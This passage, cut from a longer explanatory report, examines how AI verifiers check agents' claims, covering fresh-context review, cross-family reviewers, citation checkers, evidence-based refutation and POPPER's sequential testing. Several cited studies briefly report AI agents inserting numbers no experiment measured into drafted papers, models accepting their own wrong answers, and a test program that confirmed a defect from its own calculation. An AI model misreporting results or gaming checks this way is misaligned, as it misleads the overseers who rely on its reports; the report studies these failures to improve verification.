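| 50% | 10% | 62.5% | 14% | 1.42 |
| 9% | 10% | 32% | 14% | 0.62 |

A search that finds half of the faults and never misreads a result almost doubles d', which measures how well the verifier tells true claims from false ones. But a search that finds as few faults as o3-mini did, and misreads one true claim in ten as false, lowers d'.

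The figure for o3-mini is from early 2025, and models have since improved so much at programming that current verifiers probably find more. The rate of mistaken counterexamples matters just as much. In the online shop, a verifier that presses the payment button twice and sees two log entries still has to check whether the second is a charge or a refund.

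## Separating the verifier from the agent it checks

A verifier can try to refute a claim and still repeat the producer's mistake. Suppose the coding agent thinks that customers of the online shop pay twice only when they click quickly, and it fixes only that case. A verifier that reads this explanation will probably test only quick clicks. A second copy of the same model may reach the same theory without reading the explanation. And if the coding agent got its wrong idea about repeated payment requests from an outdated manual, a verifier that consults the same manual can get it too.

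| What the agents share | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The producer's reasoning | Give the verifier only the claim and the work itself | It may refute correct work because it lacks context |
| The model | Use a verifier from another model family (another developer's line of models) | It has gaps in its own knowledge, and its error rates need fresh measurement |
| The sources | Have the verifier find its own evidence | It takes longer, and may refute a true claim whose source it cannot find |

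### Withholding the producer's reasoning

A producer's explanation can push a verifier in either direction, as it did with the restaurant auditors and the picture judges. The simplest way to remove this influence is to run the verifier in a new session. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and the same model then looked for errors under four conditions. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error.

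| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the user's original request | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that a review in a new session clearly beat a single review in the original one. That result came from the first of three runs. Song later excluded another run because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Over the remaining runs, the 1.5-point difference could be chance (p = 0.26). A review in a new session still beat a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but the reviews from new sessions were in English and those from the original sessions were in Korean. The difference in language may have affected both the reviews and their scoring.

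Every piece contained errors, so the experiment cannot show how often each kind of review would reject flawless work.

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested whether a second round of review adds to the benefit of one fresh review. Song tried three kinds of second round on the same 30 pieces, this time with nearly all reviews in Korean. The counts are averages per piece.

| Reviews | Planted errors found | False positives | F1 |
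|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 37.6% |
| Second review with the first reviewer's questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 29.3% |
| Second review with questions and the author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 30.3% |
| Second review with no information from the first | 3.10 | 9.70 | 26.3% |

Each additional planted error came with roughly nine to twelve additional false positives. The scoring also penalised duplicate findings, which particularly hurt the independent second review, but its precision would be lower than a single review's even without that penalty. Some "false positives" may be real flaws that nobody planted. Even so, a system that rejects work after any reported fault would reject more good work with each round. The paper's introduction repeats the uncorrected March figures, but this comparison does not depend on them.

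In a pilot, the author's answers also distracted some reviewers, who began criticising the answers instead of the work. Telling them not to do this helped only a little.

Withholding context also has a drawback. In a later experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) had models from other developers review the same pieces with and without the user's original request. Arrows run from "with" to "without".

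| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that match a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.4% → 39.8% | 28.6% → 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.9% → 29.3% | 30.6% → 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% → 23.9% | 35.1% → 34.2% |

Without the request, all three found more errors, and a slightly larger share of their findings was wrong. The differences are small and Song did not test them for significance, but they look more like a lower threshold for reporting errors than better judgement. The experiment may also understate the harm from withholding the request, because a reviewer can spot many planted errors without knowing what the user wanted. In the online shop, some orders might have a deposit and a later balance payment. A verifier without this information will find two charges and reject a good fix.

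A designer can give the verifier the facts without the producer's argument. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, gives its verifier only the step under review and the full text of the earlier steps it depends on. The verifier restates the claim, checks whether those steps support it, and tries to derive the result by another route with its own tools. The producer declares which earlier steps matter, so it can still leave out an important one. In the shop, the verifier would get the complaint, the new code and the payment rules, but no explanation of why the fix should work.

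A verifier's own earlier verdicts can also mislead it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one model judged many comments on a scientific paper in a single conversation. It rated three comments about the same weakness as significant, with nearly identical reasoning, while experts consistently called them marginally significant. Giving each comment a new context takes more compute, because the model has to reread the paper every time. *VeriHarness* (2026) uses fewer contexts than one per claim. It investigates disputed and undisputed claims separately, and a fresh copy of the same model then reviews both records.

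### Using another model family

Having a model check its own answer in a fresh context helps little if it would make the same mistake again. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

The models also judged one another's wrong answers without knowing which model had produced them. After adjusting for lenient verifiers and for errors that are easy for any model to accept, Jin and colleagues found that a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepted 60% of other models' errors would accept between about 78% and 93% of its own.

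Even when models answered the questions again without seeing the original wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases.

A narrower test worked better. When a model's second answer differed from its first, the researchers turned the difference into one question about the image, such as which side a finding was on. A fresh copy of the model answered that question without seeing either earlier answer, and its observation decided the verdict. This improved the model's verdicts somewhat, overturning 23.9% of false acceptances but also 12.1% of correct ones. These were small models working on medical images, so larger models might do better without such a test.

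Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

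More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, having the same developer added 2.2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5 points. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added 6.6 points, while the increase in accuracy added about 1.4.

The 60% covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it is not a false confirmation rate. Suppose a verifier solves each problem itself and confirms the producer's answer if the two match. If it errs on half of the questions that the producer gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, its false confirmation rate is 30%. If the wrong answers matched only by chance among three wrong options, the rate would be about 17%. This verifier also refutes every correct answer that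 it cannot reach itself, so a weaker model from another family may reduce false confirmations only by adding false refutations. Kim and colleagues saw both effects when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

These figures come from multiple-choice tests, where many models can choose the same plausible wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The rates may not apply to open-ended work, where there are more ways to be wrong.

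A verifier from a different model family can still help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of accepted answers minus the producer's overall accuracy. This equals the base rate of errors minus the share of confirmations that are false. In the invented example from the first section, the gain is 5 percentage points for the neutral verifier and 16 for the sceptical one. The measure assumes that the producer can keep trying until the verifier accepts an answer, so the only consequence of a false refutation is another attempt.

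For strong reasoning models, gains were largest when the verifier came from another family, smaller within a family, and minimal when a model checked its own answers. Part of this difference could arise because a strong model checking itself has few mistakes to remove. But the false confirmation rates also favour verifiers from other families, since models that solved more problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves less for a second check to find. Their keyword search found signs of self-checking in 96% of Qwen3's answers.

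Song's later experiment compares reviewers on longer pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6. With the same instructions and without seeing the original request, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 32.1% and a fresh copy of Claude reached 28.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the two models found partly different errors. In the first run, one review by each model together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (57%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (43%). Across all runs, the mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and the Claude pairs found 30% to 43%.

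Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors that allow a comparison, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work in the original session.

The outside reviewers also made mistakes because they lacked knowledge that the producer had. By a keyword count, these gaps caused about 9% of their false positives. In most of these cases, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. In the shop, the reviewer might reject a good fix because the code uses a function introduced after the reviewer was trained. Giving the reviewer access to current documentation would probably prevent some of these errors.

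Switching to a different model family can reverse the direction of a verifier's errors. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), Mistral-7B accepted about 71% of wrong outputs. A statistical estimate of error rates underestimated false acceptances in all eight set-ups with Qwen models, and underestimated false rejections by about 53 percentage points with Llama-3-8B. A designer who switches models should therefore measure both error rates again on outputs whose correctness is known.

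### Finding the evidence separately

A verifier that uses a different model can still repeat an agent's mistake if it reads only the passage the agent selected. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that requires agents to cite a source for each claim, then fetches that source itself. If an agent claims that a user's savings goal is $20,000, ordinary code compares the figure with the stored value. A claim that needs interpretation, such as that one-off purchases caused February's overspending, goes to a model that receives only the claim and the cited passage.

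A verifier that retrieves each cited source and checks the quotation against it catches invented sources and misquotations. It also rejects any claim whose source it cannot retrieve, so a broken link can cause a false refutation. Because the agent being checked still chooses the source, an accurate quotation from an outdated manual will pass. To catch that, the verifier needs to look for evidence independently, for instance by comparing a shop's log with the payment company's records.

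*Beyond Self-Critique* tests whether different roles can separate agents that share a model and sources. Its system, VerifyAgent, retrieves scientific abstracts about a hypothesis and turns them into a list of claims, each marked as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. An Advocate looks for support and a Skeptic looks for weaknesses, without seeing each other's arguments. An Arbitrator then updates the list. All three run on DeepSeek-R1-32B.

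Across 40 hypotheses, the claims of the two opposing roles had an average similarity in meaning of 0.852, compared with 0.918 when both roles had the same style of prompt. The system treats any score above 0.85 as a sign that the roles have collapsed into one, and the opposing roles' average was just above that threshold. Lower similarity does not mean that the agents make different mistakes, because the score is computed from numerical summaries of text, and a claim and its denial often look similar when they share a topic. The experiment had no reference verdicts to measure errors against, and no comparison with a mixed group of models.

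VerifyAgent stops when its list of claims has nearly stopped changing, which the paper calls epistemic convergence control. After each round, it divides the number of claims whose status or confidence changed by the length of the old or new list, whichever is longer, and stops if the result is below 0.10. This took an average of 8.3 model calls per hypothesis, compared with 19.5 for a fixed three rounds. But in 36 of the 40 runs nothing changed after the first round, because every question the system asked in the test got the reply that there was no more context. In 77.5% of runs, more than 30% of the claims were still unresolved.

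### A field case: Refute-or-Promote

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) combined claim-only review, a second model family and mandatory tests in a 31-day search for software defects. The search covered seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the official C++ standard. Maintainers of such software receive many plausible but false reports from language models. The project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed its reward programme after such reports drove the share of confirmed submissions below 5%.

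Here, the claim under review is that a defect exists. A false confirmation wastes a maintainer's time, and a false refutation leaves a real defect unreported. Suspected defects passed through five steps:

1. **Search.** Several agents searched different parts of the software. For each suspicion, they had to explain why it might be wrong.
2. **First review.** One agent argued that the defect was real, and two others had to disprove it. Those two saw only the claim. One refutation grounded in the code was enough to reject it.
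3. **Second review.** Two agents argued for the defect and three against. One opponent read the full earlier analysis, one read only the claim, and a third, running on a stronger model, read a selective summary.
4. **Test.** A test had to confirm the defect before anyone reported it. For the C++ standard, which nobody can run like a program, disagreement between compilers or acceptance by the standards committee took the place of a test.
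5. **Outside critic.** A model from another family received a short summary and pointers to the relevant code.

The agents rejected about 135 of roughly 171 suspected defects (79%). In two later campaigns, for which Agarwal had set the protocol in advance, they rejected 25 of 30 (83%).

The first review removed about 63% of the candidates and the second about 42% of the rest. That would leave about 37 candidates before the test and the critic, only one more than the 36 that survived the whole process. Yet Agarwal credits the critic alone with about five rejections. These figures are too rough to show which stage mattered most, because he sorted the rejections into stages afterwards and some campaigns added candidates along the way.

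The clearest evidence for the outside critic comes from one campaign, in which the critic found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that agents from the first family had approved, and three bugs that they had missed. One example also supports claim-only review. Three agents misread a specification in the same way, and a stronger model from the same family, starting without their analysis, caught the mistake.

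#### Two unanimous mistakes

In an early campaign of more than 80 agents, ten dedicated reviewers all agreed that a reported serious defect was real. Another agent then built the software and ran three test cases, which showed that the defect did not exist. The reviewers had all relied on the same mistaken assumption, so their agreement was little stronger as evidence than a single reviewer's opinion. Agarwal made testing mandatory because of this incident.

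In one of the two later campaigns, the reviewers unanimously rejected a real defect because triggering it seemed to require an implausibly large input. It survived only because a human overrode the verdict. Another agent, whose task was to find an easier way to trigger the defect, then found a much smaller input. The defect later received an official vulnerability number. If it counts as one of the five survivors out of 30, the reviewers alone would have kept only four.

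The second mistake shows a weakness in giving reviewers a duty to disprove. They can stop as soon as they find a good objection, even if a little more work would answer it. The agents arguing for the defect were meant to prevent this, but in this case they did not.

#### How far the figures go

The 79% rejection rate does not show how often the verifier was wrong. If all 36 survivors were real defects, the false refutation rate would be zero if none of the 135 rejected candidates was real, but 50% if 36 of them were. The rejection rate would be 79% in either case, and a verifier that rejected 79% of candidates at random would have the same rate. Agarwal did not measure recall, the share of real defects that the process kept.

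Outside acceptance is a partial check on the surviving reports. For the security software, Agarwal lists four vulnerabilities with official numbers and eight fixes that maintainers adopted, together about a third of the 36. Some of the other reports were still under review or confidential.

The two later campaigns are better evidence than the overall total, but their protocol was not entirely fixed. In one, a test program seemed to confirm a defect because it reacted to its own calculation instead of the software's behaviour. Agarwal then added a rule against such tests.

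Agarwal also never removed one component at a time to see what it contributed. He supports the design by citing Song's original result that a fresh session outperforms a single self-review, but the corrected version no longer establishes that advantage. One person with relevant expertise ran the whole project, chose the targets and improved the instructions as it progressed, so his judgement may account for much of its success. To separate these influences, other operators would need to run the same candidates, including some that experts had already confirmed as real, with and without each component.

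## Requiring evidence for a refutation

A verifier required to object will nearly always find an objection, so an objection alone should not count as a refutation. Under a stricter rule, the verifier may refute a claim only if it can point to a failed test, a source that contradicts the claim, or a counterexample that someone else can check. If it cannot settle an objection, it abstains.

Language models can write plausible objections to both correct and incorrect work, so an objection is weak evidence that the work is wrong. A failed test is stronger evidence, because correct work seldom fails a well-designed test. In Agarwal's search for software defects, ten reviewers agreed on a defect that a single test then disproved. Requiring evidence should therefore reduce false refutations but increase abstentions. It also helps the producer, which can rerun a failed test but can do little with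 an objection like "this looks fragile".

Confirmations also need evidence, since a verifier that found no fault may not have looked for one. A verifier that confirms an output should name at least one test that a wrong output would probably have failed.

### Turning an objection into a test

Suppose the claim is that the online shop no longer charges customers twice. The verifier objects that if a customer's connection drops just after payment, the browser may send the request again. This objection could be raised against almost any payment code, so the verifier needs evidence that it applies to this code. Before running anything, the verifier writes down a test and what each result would mean.

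In the test, the verifier pays for one order in the test shop and cuts the connection after the payment company receives the request but before its reply arrives. The verifier then reconnects, lets the browser retry, and counts the charges for that order in the payment company's records.

| Result | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| Two charges for the full price | Refutes the claim |
| One charge | Dismisses the objection |
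| No charge, or the connection dropped at the wrong moment | Repeats the test, and abstains if it still cannot run it properly |

A control makes the middle row more trustworthy. The verifier runs the same test on a copy of the shop with its protection against repeated requests switched off. If that copy also produces only one charge, the test cannot detect the fault, and a single charge from the real shop is weak evidence that the real shop lacks it.

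Specifying in advance which outcomes would settle a suspicion stops the verifier from interpreting the result to fit that suspicion, for example by counting a refund as a second charge. The verifier can use written suspicions, such as those in BLACKSWAN, to know what to investigate, and the stated outcomes to know what would settle each one.

### Objections that look like refutations

In *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results in economic theory about incentives in university grading, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them, and Koren checked the objections by hand. A substantial share of the objections were false alarms. Codex reported standard conventions as errors, flagged results for lacking generality they did not need, and read too much into degenerate (extreme or trivial) cases.

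The genuine objections came with a concrete counterexample or pointed to a specific step that did not follow, and they overturned three claims that Koren had believed. One claim was that a scheme left incentives unchanged however chance events turned out. Codex found a counterexample with two students taking the same two courses, and the claim held only as a statement about averages. The evidence is a single worked example in a draft whose mathematics Koren calls unverified, so it illustrates the kinds of false refutation but does not show how common they are.

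The examples below apply Koren's categories to the shop and add two more, which appear in the citation checkers and coding verifier discussed next.

| Kind of false refutation | Example |
|---|---|
| Convention taken for an error | The verifier reports a charge of 4,999 for an order of €49.99, but the payment company records amounts in cents |
| Demand for unnecessary generality | It rejects the fix because it would fail with a second payment company, which the shop does not use |
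| Over-read degenerate case | It pays for an empty basket twice and finds two charges of zero |
| Over-literal reading | It rejects a working fix because the request mentioned one function and the agent changed two |
| Absence taken for contradiction | It cannot find an order in one log and concludes that the payment failed |

Requiring evidence does not remove all mistaken refutations, because some rest on a real observation. The two charges of zero did happen, but they cost the customer nothing. The verifier must therefore also explain why its observation contradicts the claim as the user meant it.

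### Citation checkers that treat a missing record as proof

Citation checking shows how much damage the last kind of mistake can do. Language models sometimes invent references, and scientific conferences have begun to screen papers for them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested automatic checkers on genuine references from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and on false ones, most of them made by altering genuine entries. Some language models judged from memory, while others were allowed up to five lookups per entry.

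Here the claim is that a citation is genuine, so flagging a genuine citation is a false refutation.

| Checker | False citations flagged | Genuine citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with the rule-based checker as a tool | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the rule-based checker as a tool | 99.0% | 43.1% |
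| Rule-based checker alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |

The models with lookups tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found no match. But each database covers only part of the literature, so a real paper is often missing from one of them. If each of three databases lacked 15% of genuine papers, independently of the others, flagging entries missing from any one database would wrongly flag 39% of genuine citations, while flagging only those missing from all three would wrongly flag 0.3%. In practice the second figure would be higher, because the gaps overlap and an obscure paper may be missing from every database.

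The published rates imply that lookups helped GPT-5.1 separate false citations from genuine ones better than it did from memory, raising its d' from about 1.2 to 1.9. The problem was how the models interpreted a failed search. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging an entry only if several sources lack it or a record contradicts its details, and sending it to a person if only one source lacks it.

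The rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, has an advantage in this comparison because the same researchers developed it alongside the benchmark. They treat its results as an upper bound. It also abstained on about 14% of entries, which were scored as genuine. Nearly all the false citations it missed were among these.

#### When 2% of citations are invented

The test set contained slightly more false citations than genuine ones. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of false citations in papers submitted to a conference, which would mean 20 false citations and 980 genuine ones in every 1,000.

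| Checker | Invented citations flagged | Genuine citations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 with the rule-based checker | 20 | 422 | 4% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 16 | 50 | 25% |

In a paper with 50 references, one of them invented, GPT-5.1 with the databases would wrongly flag about 23 genuine ones. Per 1,000 citations, it catches about three more invented ones than the rule-based checker and wrongly flags about 418 more genuine ones. It is the better choice only if missing an invented citation does at least 140 times as much harm as wrongly flagging a genuine one. Few conferences would accept this trade-off, because each flag is in effect an accusation against a named author.

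Abstention can preserve most of the detection. In a two-stage version, the rule-based checker decides the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model with lookups. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage and unresolved entries flagged, this version caught 99.0% of false citations and flagged 3.7% of genuine ones. If 2% of citations were false, about 35% of its flags would be right. The rule-based checker's advantage also applies to this result. The second stage can only add flags, yet the 3.7% is lower than the first stage's 5.1%, so the two figures probably come from different runs.

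A gap in a model's knowledge can have the same effect as a missing database record. GPT-5.1, working from memory, flagged 75.9% of genuine citations to papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1% for the older papers in the main set. Many of the newer papers probably appeared after its training data ended, and it treated unfamiliar work as invented.

### Tying the verdict to a test

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built an evidence requirement into a system that checks the work of coding agents. Six language-model roles gather and assess the evidence, and ordinary code turns it into a verdict. One role lists the claims in the agent's work. Another derives the conditions for success from the task alone, so the agent cannot redefine its goal. A critic then tests these conditions by looking for a wrong solution that would meet them all and a correct solution that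 would fail one. The other roles propose a check for each condition, run it and audit the result.

A refutation counts only if the evidence is conclusive. If a weaker check goes against a claim, the claim stays unverified. Weaker checks may still support a claim, but the system then labels it "supported" instead of "verified" and lists the assumptions involved.

In the test, the system ranked five recorded agent runs for each of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed runs, it ranked a successful run at the top 30 times, compared with 24 for a verifier that scored the written record using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A tie for first place counted as a success if it included a successful run, which may favour a system that sorts runs into a few verdicts. These results do not show the system's rates of false confirmation and false refutation,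 because picking the best of five runs differs from accepting or rejecting each one.

The six misses show where an evidence requirement can still fail. In two, the verifier confirmed a failed run using evidence the agent itself had produced. In another two, it refuted the task's only successful run because it read the task too literally. One of these tasks named three software packages, and the verifier rejected a working program for also importing `sys`, a standard part of Python. In the last two, the verifier could not run the decisive checks.

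Sun and colleagues re-judged some runs with a stronger model. In one case, the first model had refuted a correct run because no output showed the required version number of a package. The stronger model correctly did not treat the missing printout as proof that the version was wrong. But it also rejected the program that imported `sys`. Deciding whether evidence is conclusive still takes judgement, and a model can get this wrong however strict the rule is.

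The requirement for a concrete counterexample was also useful. One program computed a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and passed the benchmark's tests. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one that the program got wrong. This matrix was a valid input because the task covered any real matrix of up to ten rows and columns, though it might look degenerate because its entries ranged in size from less than 1 to about 10²³. The benchmark had checked only one random matrix of each size, so scoring the verifier against it would have counted this correct refutation as a false one.

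Such checking took tens of minutes per run, and when an agent used the verifier while working, the whole job took about ten times as long.

#### Judging a sceptic by its own rules

*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) used physical laws as tests. The system turns a written request into a simulation of a material's internal structure, such as the growth of crystal grains in copper. Small grains disappear as larger ones grow, so an agent called the Skeptic rejects a run in which the number of grains rises. The Skeptic also checks that the run finished, that it started with the requested number of grains, and that growth followed a known law.

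According to this law, the inverse of the number of grains increases linearly over time. The Skeptic requires an R² of at least 0.90, where 1 means a perfect fit. On a benchmark of 25 tasks, 19 simulations finished with measurable grain growth and 15 passed the Skeptic's tests.

The count of 15 shows how many runs satisfied the benchmark's rules, but it does not independently measure how well the Skeptic judges, because the Skeptic applies the same growth law and cut-off. A correct simulation could fail both the benchmark and the Skeptic if it was short and had an R² of 0.88, and a wrong one could pass both if it grew along a straight line.

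A separate check suggests the law misses some errors. In one set of simulations at different temperatures, the fits at 600 K and above had an R² of 0.90 to 0.95, but the activation energy (how strongly growth depends on temperature) was 0.296 eV, 29% above the 0.23 eV the user had specified. A later set of 1,000 simulations, corrected for the limited size of the simulated area, gave 0.228 eV.

Some physical laws make stronger tests than others. When an iron–chromium alloy separates into two phases, its total composition must stay the same, so the Skeptic rejects a run if the total drifts by more than one part in 100,000. Such a drift shows that something is wrong with the simulation. But a poor fit to the growth law may only mean that the simulation stopped too soon, and then the Skeptic would do better to abstain.

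#### Comparing numbers with a record

In *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a system that runs experiments and writes research papers, ordinary code does the final numerical check. The system keeps a registry of every value its experiments produce, which the writing agent can read but not change. After the agent drafts a paper, a program extracts each number and looks for it in the registry. An unmatched number in the abstract, experiments or results leads to rejection, while a visible placeholder replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere.

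The researchers tested this on ten topics, with three attempts at each, and counted the best one. With the registry, 3 of the 10 papers scored high enough for acceptance. Without it, 5 did, but 3 of those contained values that no experiment had measured. The registry therefore lowered the apparent success rate, but the number of accepted papers without such values was 3 with it and 2 without it. Ten topics are too few to say whether the registry affects the quality of papers without such values. The comparison also does not count legitimate numbers that the check rejected, which could include a percentage that the agent correctly calculated from two measured values but that the registry lacks.

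A number can match the registry and still be useless. For one topic, the system compared eight ways of choosing a model from a small sample and measured exactly zero bias for all eight. The experiment had failed, but the zeros passed the check because they were real measurements. The registry shows where a number came from, but a separate check is needed to determine whether the number helps answer the question.

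### Adding up evidence from several tests

Some claims have many weak tests but no decisive one. A gene's role in a disease, for example, may leave traces in several datasets, but each trace could also be due to chance. If the agent runs test after test and accepts the claim at the first positive result, false confirmations become likely. Five independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a false positive, have a 41% chance of producing at least one.

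*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that controls this risk. It starts from the null hypothesis, that the claimed effect does not exist, and looks for evidence against it.

1. **Design a test.** An agent names something that must hold if the null hypothesis is true, such as that a gene is equally active in two kinds of cell. It sees how the datasets are organised but not the data.
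2. **Check its relevance.** A language model judges whether the null hypothesis really implies that statement, and discards the test if the link is too weak.
3. **Run the test.** Another agent writes and runs the analysis. It reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the statement is true.
4. **Convert the p-value.** The system turns it into an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.
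5. **Multiply.** It multiplies the e-values from all tests so far.
6. **Decide.** It accepts the claim once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false confirmation rate that the user will tolerate. Otherwise it tries another test, until it runs out of attempts.

The conversion is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

If κ is 0.5, this becomes e = 0.5 / √p. A p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of about 2.2, a p-value of 0.25 gives exactly 1, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. Weak results therefore reduce the product, so the agent cannot ignore them.

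*Popper handout* suggests thinking of an e-value as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler's average wealth stays at or below 1. The chance of having 10 units or more is then at most 1 in 10, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. This limit still holds if the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 10.

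Huang and colleagues give an example for the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The e-values here are calculated with κ = 0.5, which reproduces the published products.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the proteins interact physically? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does the gene's activity vary together with that of related genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
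| Do variants that affect the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants of the gene go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

With α at 0.1, the product must reach 10, so the system accepts the claim after the fourth test. The published total is possible only if the failed third test counted as 0.5, the value for a completely negative result.

#### Which error the method limits

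POPPER limits the false confirmation rate, so at an α of 0.1 it should accept at most 10% of false claims. It sets no limit on how many true claims it fails to accept. A claim without enough evidence to be accepted is "unvalidated", which amounts to an abstention. A system that treated unvalidated claims as refuted would wrongly reject many true ones.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

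- If the null hypothesis is true, every statement that the agents test must be true as well.
- Each p-value must be valid given everything the agents already know, and the models' training must be independent of the data.
- The decision to stop may depend only on the results so far.

The second assumption is doubtful for public datasets, since a model may have read papers about them during training and chosen its tests accordingly.

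The researchers created false claims for the tests by shuffling columns of data, which removed the real relationships. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and set α at 0.1. DiscoveryBench covers hypotheses from published research in six fields, and the other two sets concern genes that regulate immune signals.

| Test set | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | False claims accepted without the relevance check |
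|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 10.3% | 63.8% | 13.4% |
| Interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| Interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 30.0% |

The measured error stayed close to the limit, and about four in ten true claims were not accepted. On the two gene sets, removing the relevance check more than tripled the error. Even with the check, the first assumption held only roughly. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests and found that the null hypothesis strongly implied the tested statement in 77% of them, compared with 85% according to the checker. The weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 23% of false claims on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 set, so the formula cannot make up for badly designed or badly run tests. More false claims might also be accepted on real data, which contain many misleading correlations that shuffled data lack.

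The number of false confirmations still depends on the base rate of true hypotheses. If a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses and only 100 are true, accepting 10% of the false ones and 60% of the true ones gives 90 false confirmations and 60 correct ones. Lowering α to 0.01 would reduce the false confirmations to at most 9, but the product would have to reach 100 and fewer true claims would pass.

This method would be needlessly elaborate for the double-charging bug, because one genuine double charge refutes the claim. It suits claims that allow exceptions, such as the claim that a new payment page reduces abandoned orders.

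### When no decisive test exists

A refutation does not always require an experiment. In another of Koren's trials, a model acting as reviewer rejected a scheme meant to reward honest grading, because a teacher who always reported the same value would do better than an honest one. This argument counts as a counterexample without an experiment because anyone who follows it can check it.

Other objections stay open because testing them is currently impossible or too expensive. The verifier can then split the claim into a part it can test today and a part it can't. It can't test "customers will never pay twice" in full, because that covers every future payment, but it can test "each of these ten situations produces one charge". It can confirm this narrower claim, abstain on the rest, and name the evidence that would settle the rest. In the shop, that evidence might be a daily count of double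 charges after the fix goes live.

Some claims rest on judgement, such as the claim that a new version of the code is easier to maintain. A verifier can give reasons to doubt such a claim, but no failed test will settle it. Requiring a failed test may lead the verifier to check something easier instead, such as the number of lines. It should pass its reasons to whoever makes the decision, without calling them a refutation.

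Abstentions will be most common where claims are hardest to test, so the system's rule for uncertain outputs matters most there.

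## Combining verdicts and reviewing refuted claims

Using several verifiers protects a system against one verifier's mistakes, but the system then needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three verifiers check whether a fix has stopped the online shop from charging customers twice. A veto rule rejects the fix if any verifier refutes it, a majority rule if at least two do, and the most lenient rule only if all three do.

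Suppose also that each verifier has a false confirmation rate of 30% and a false refutation rate of 10%, never abstains, and errs independently of the others. The veto rule accepts a false claim only if all three verifiers wrongly confirm it, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. It accepts a true claim only if all three confirm it, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so it rejects 27.1% of true claims.

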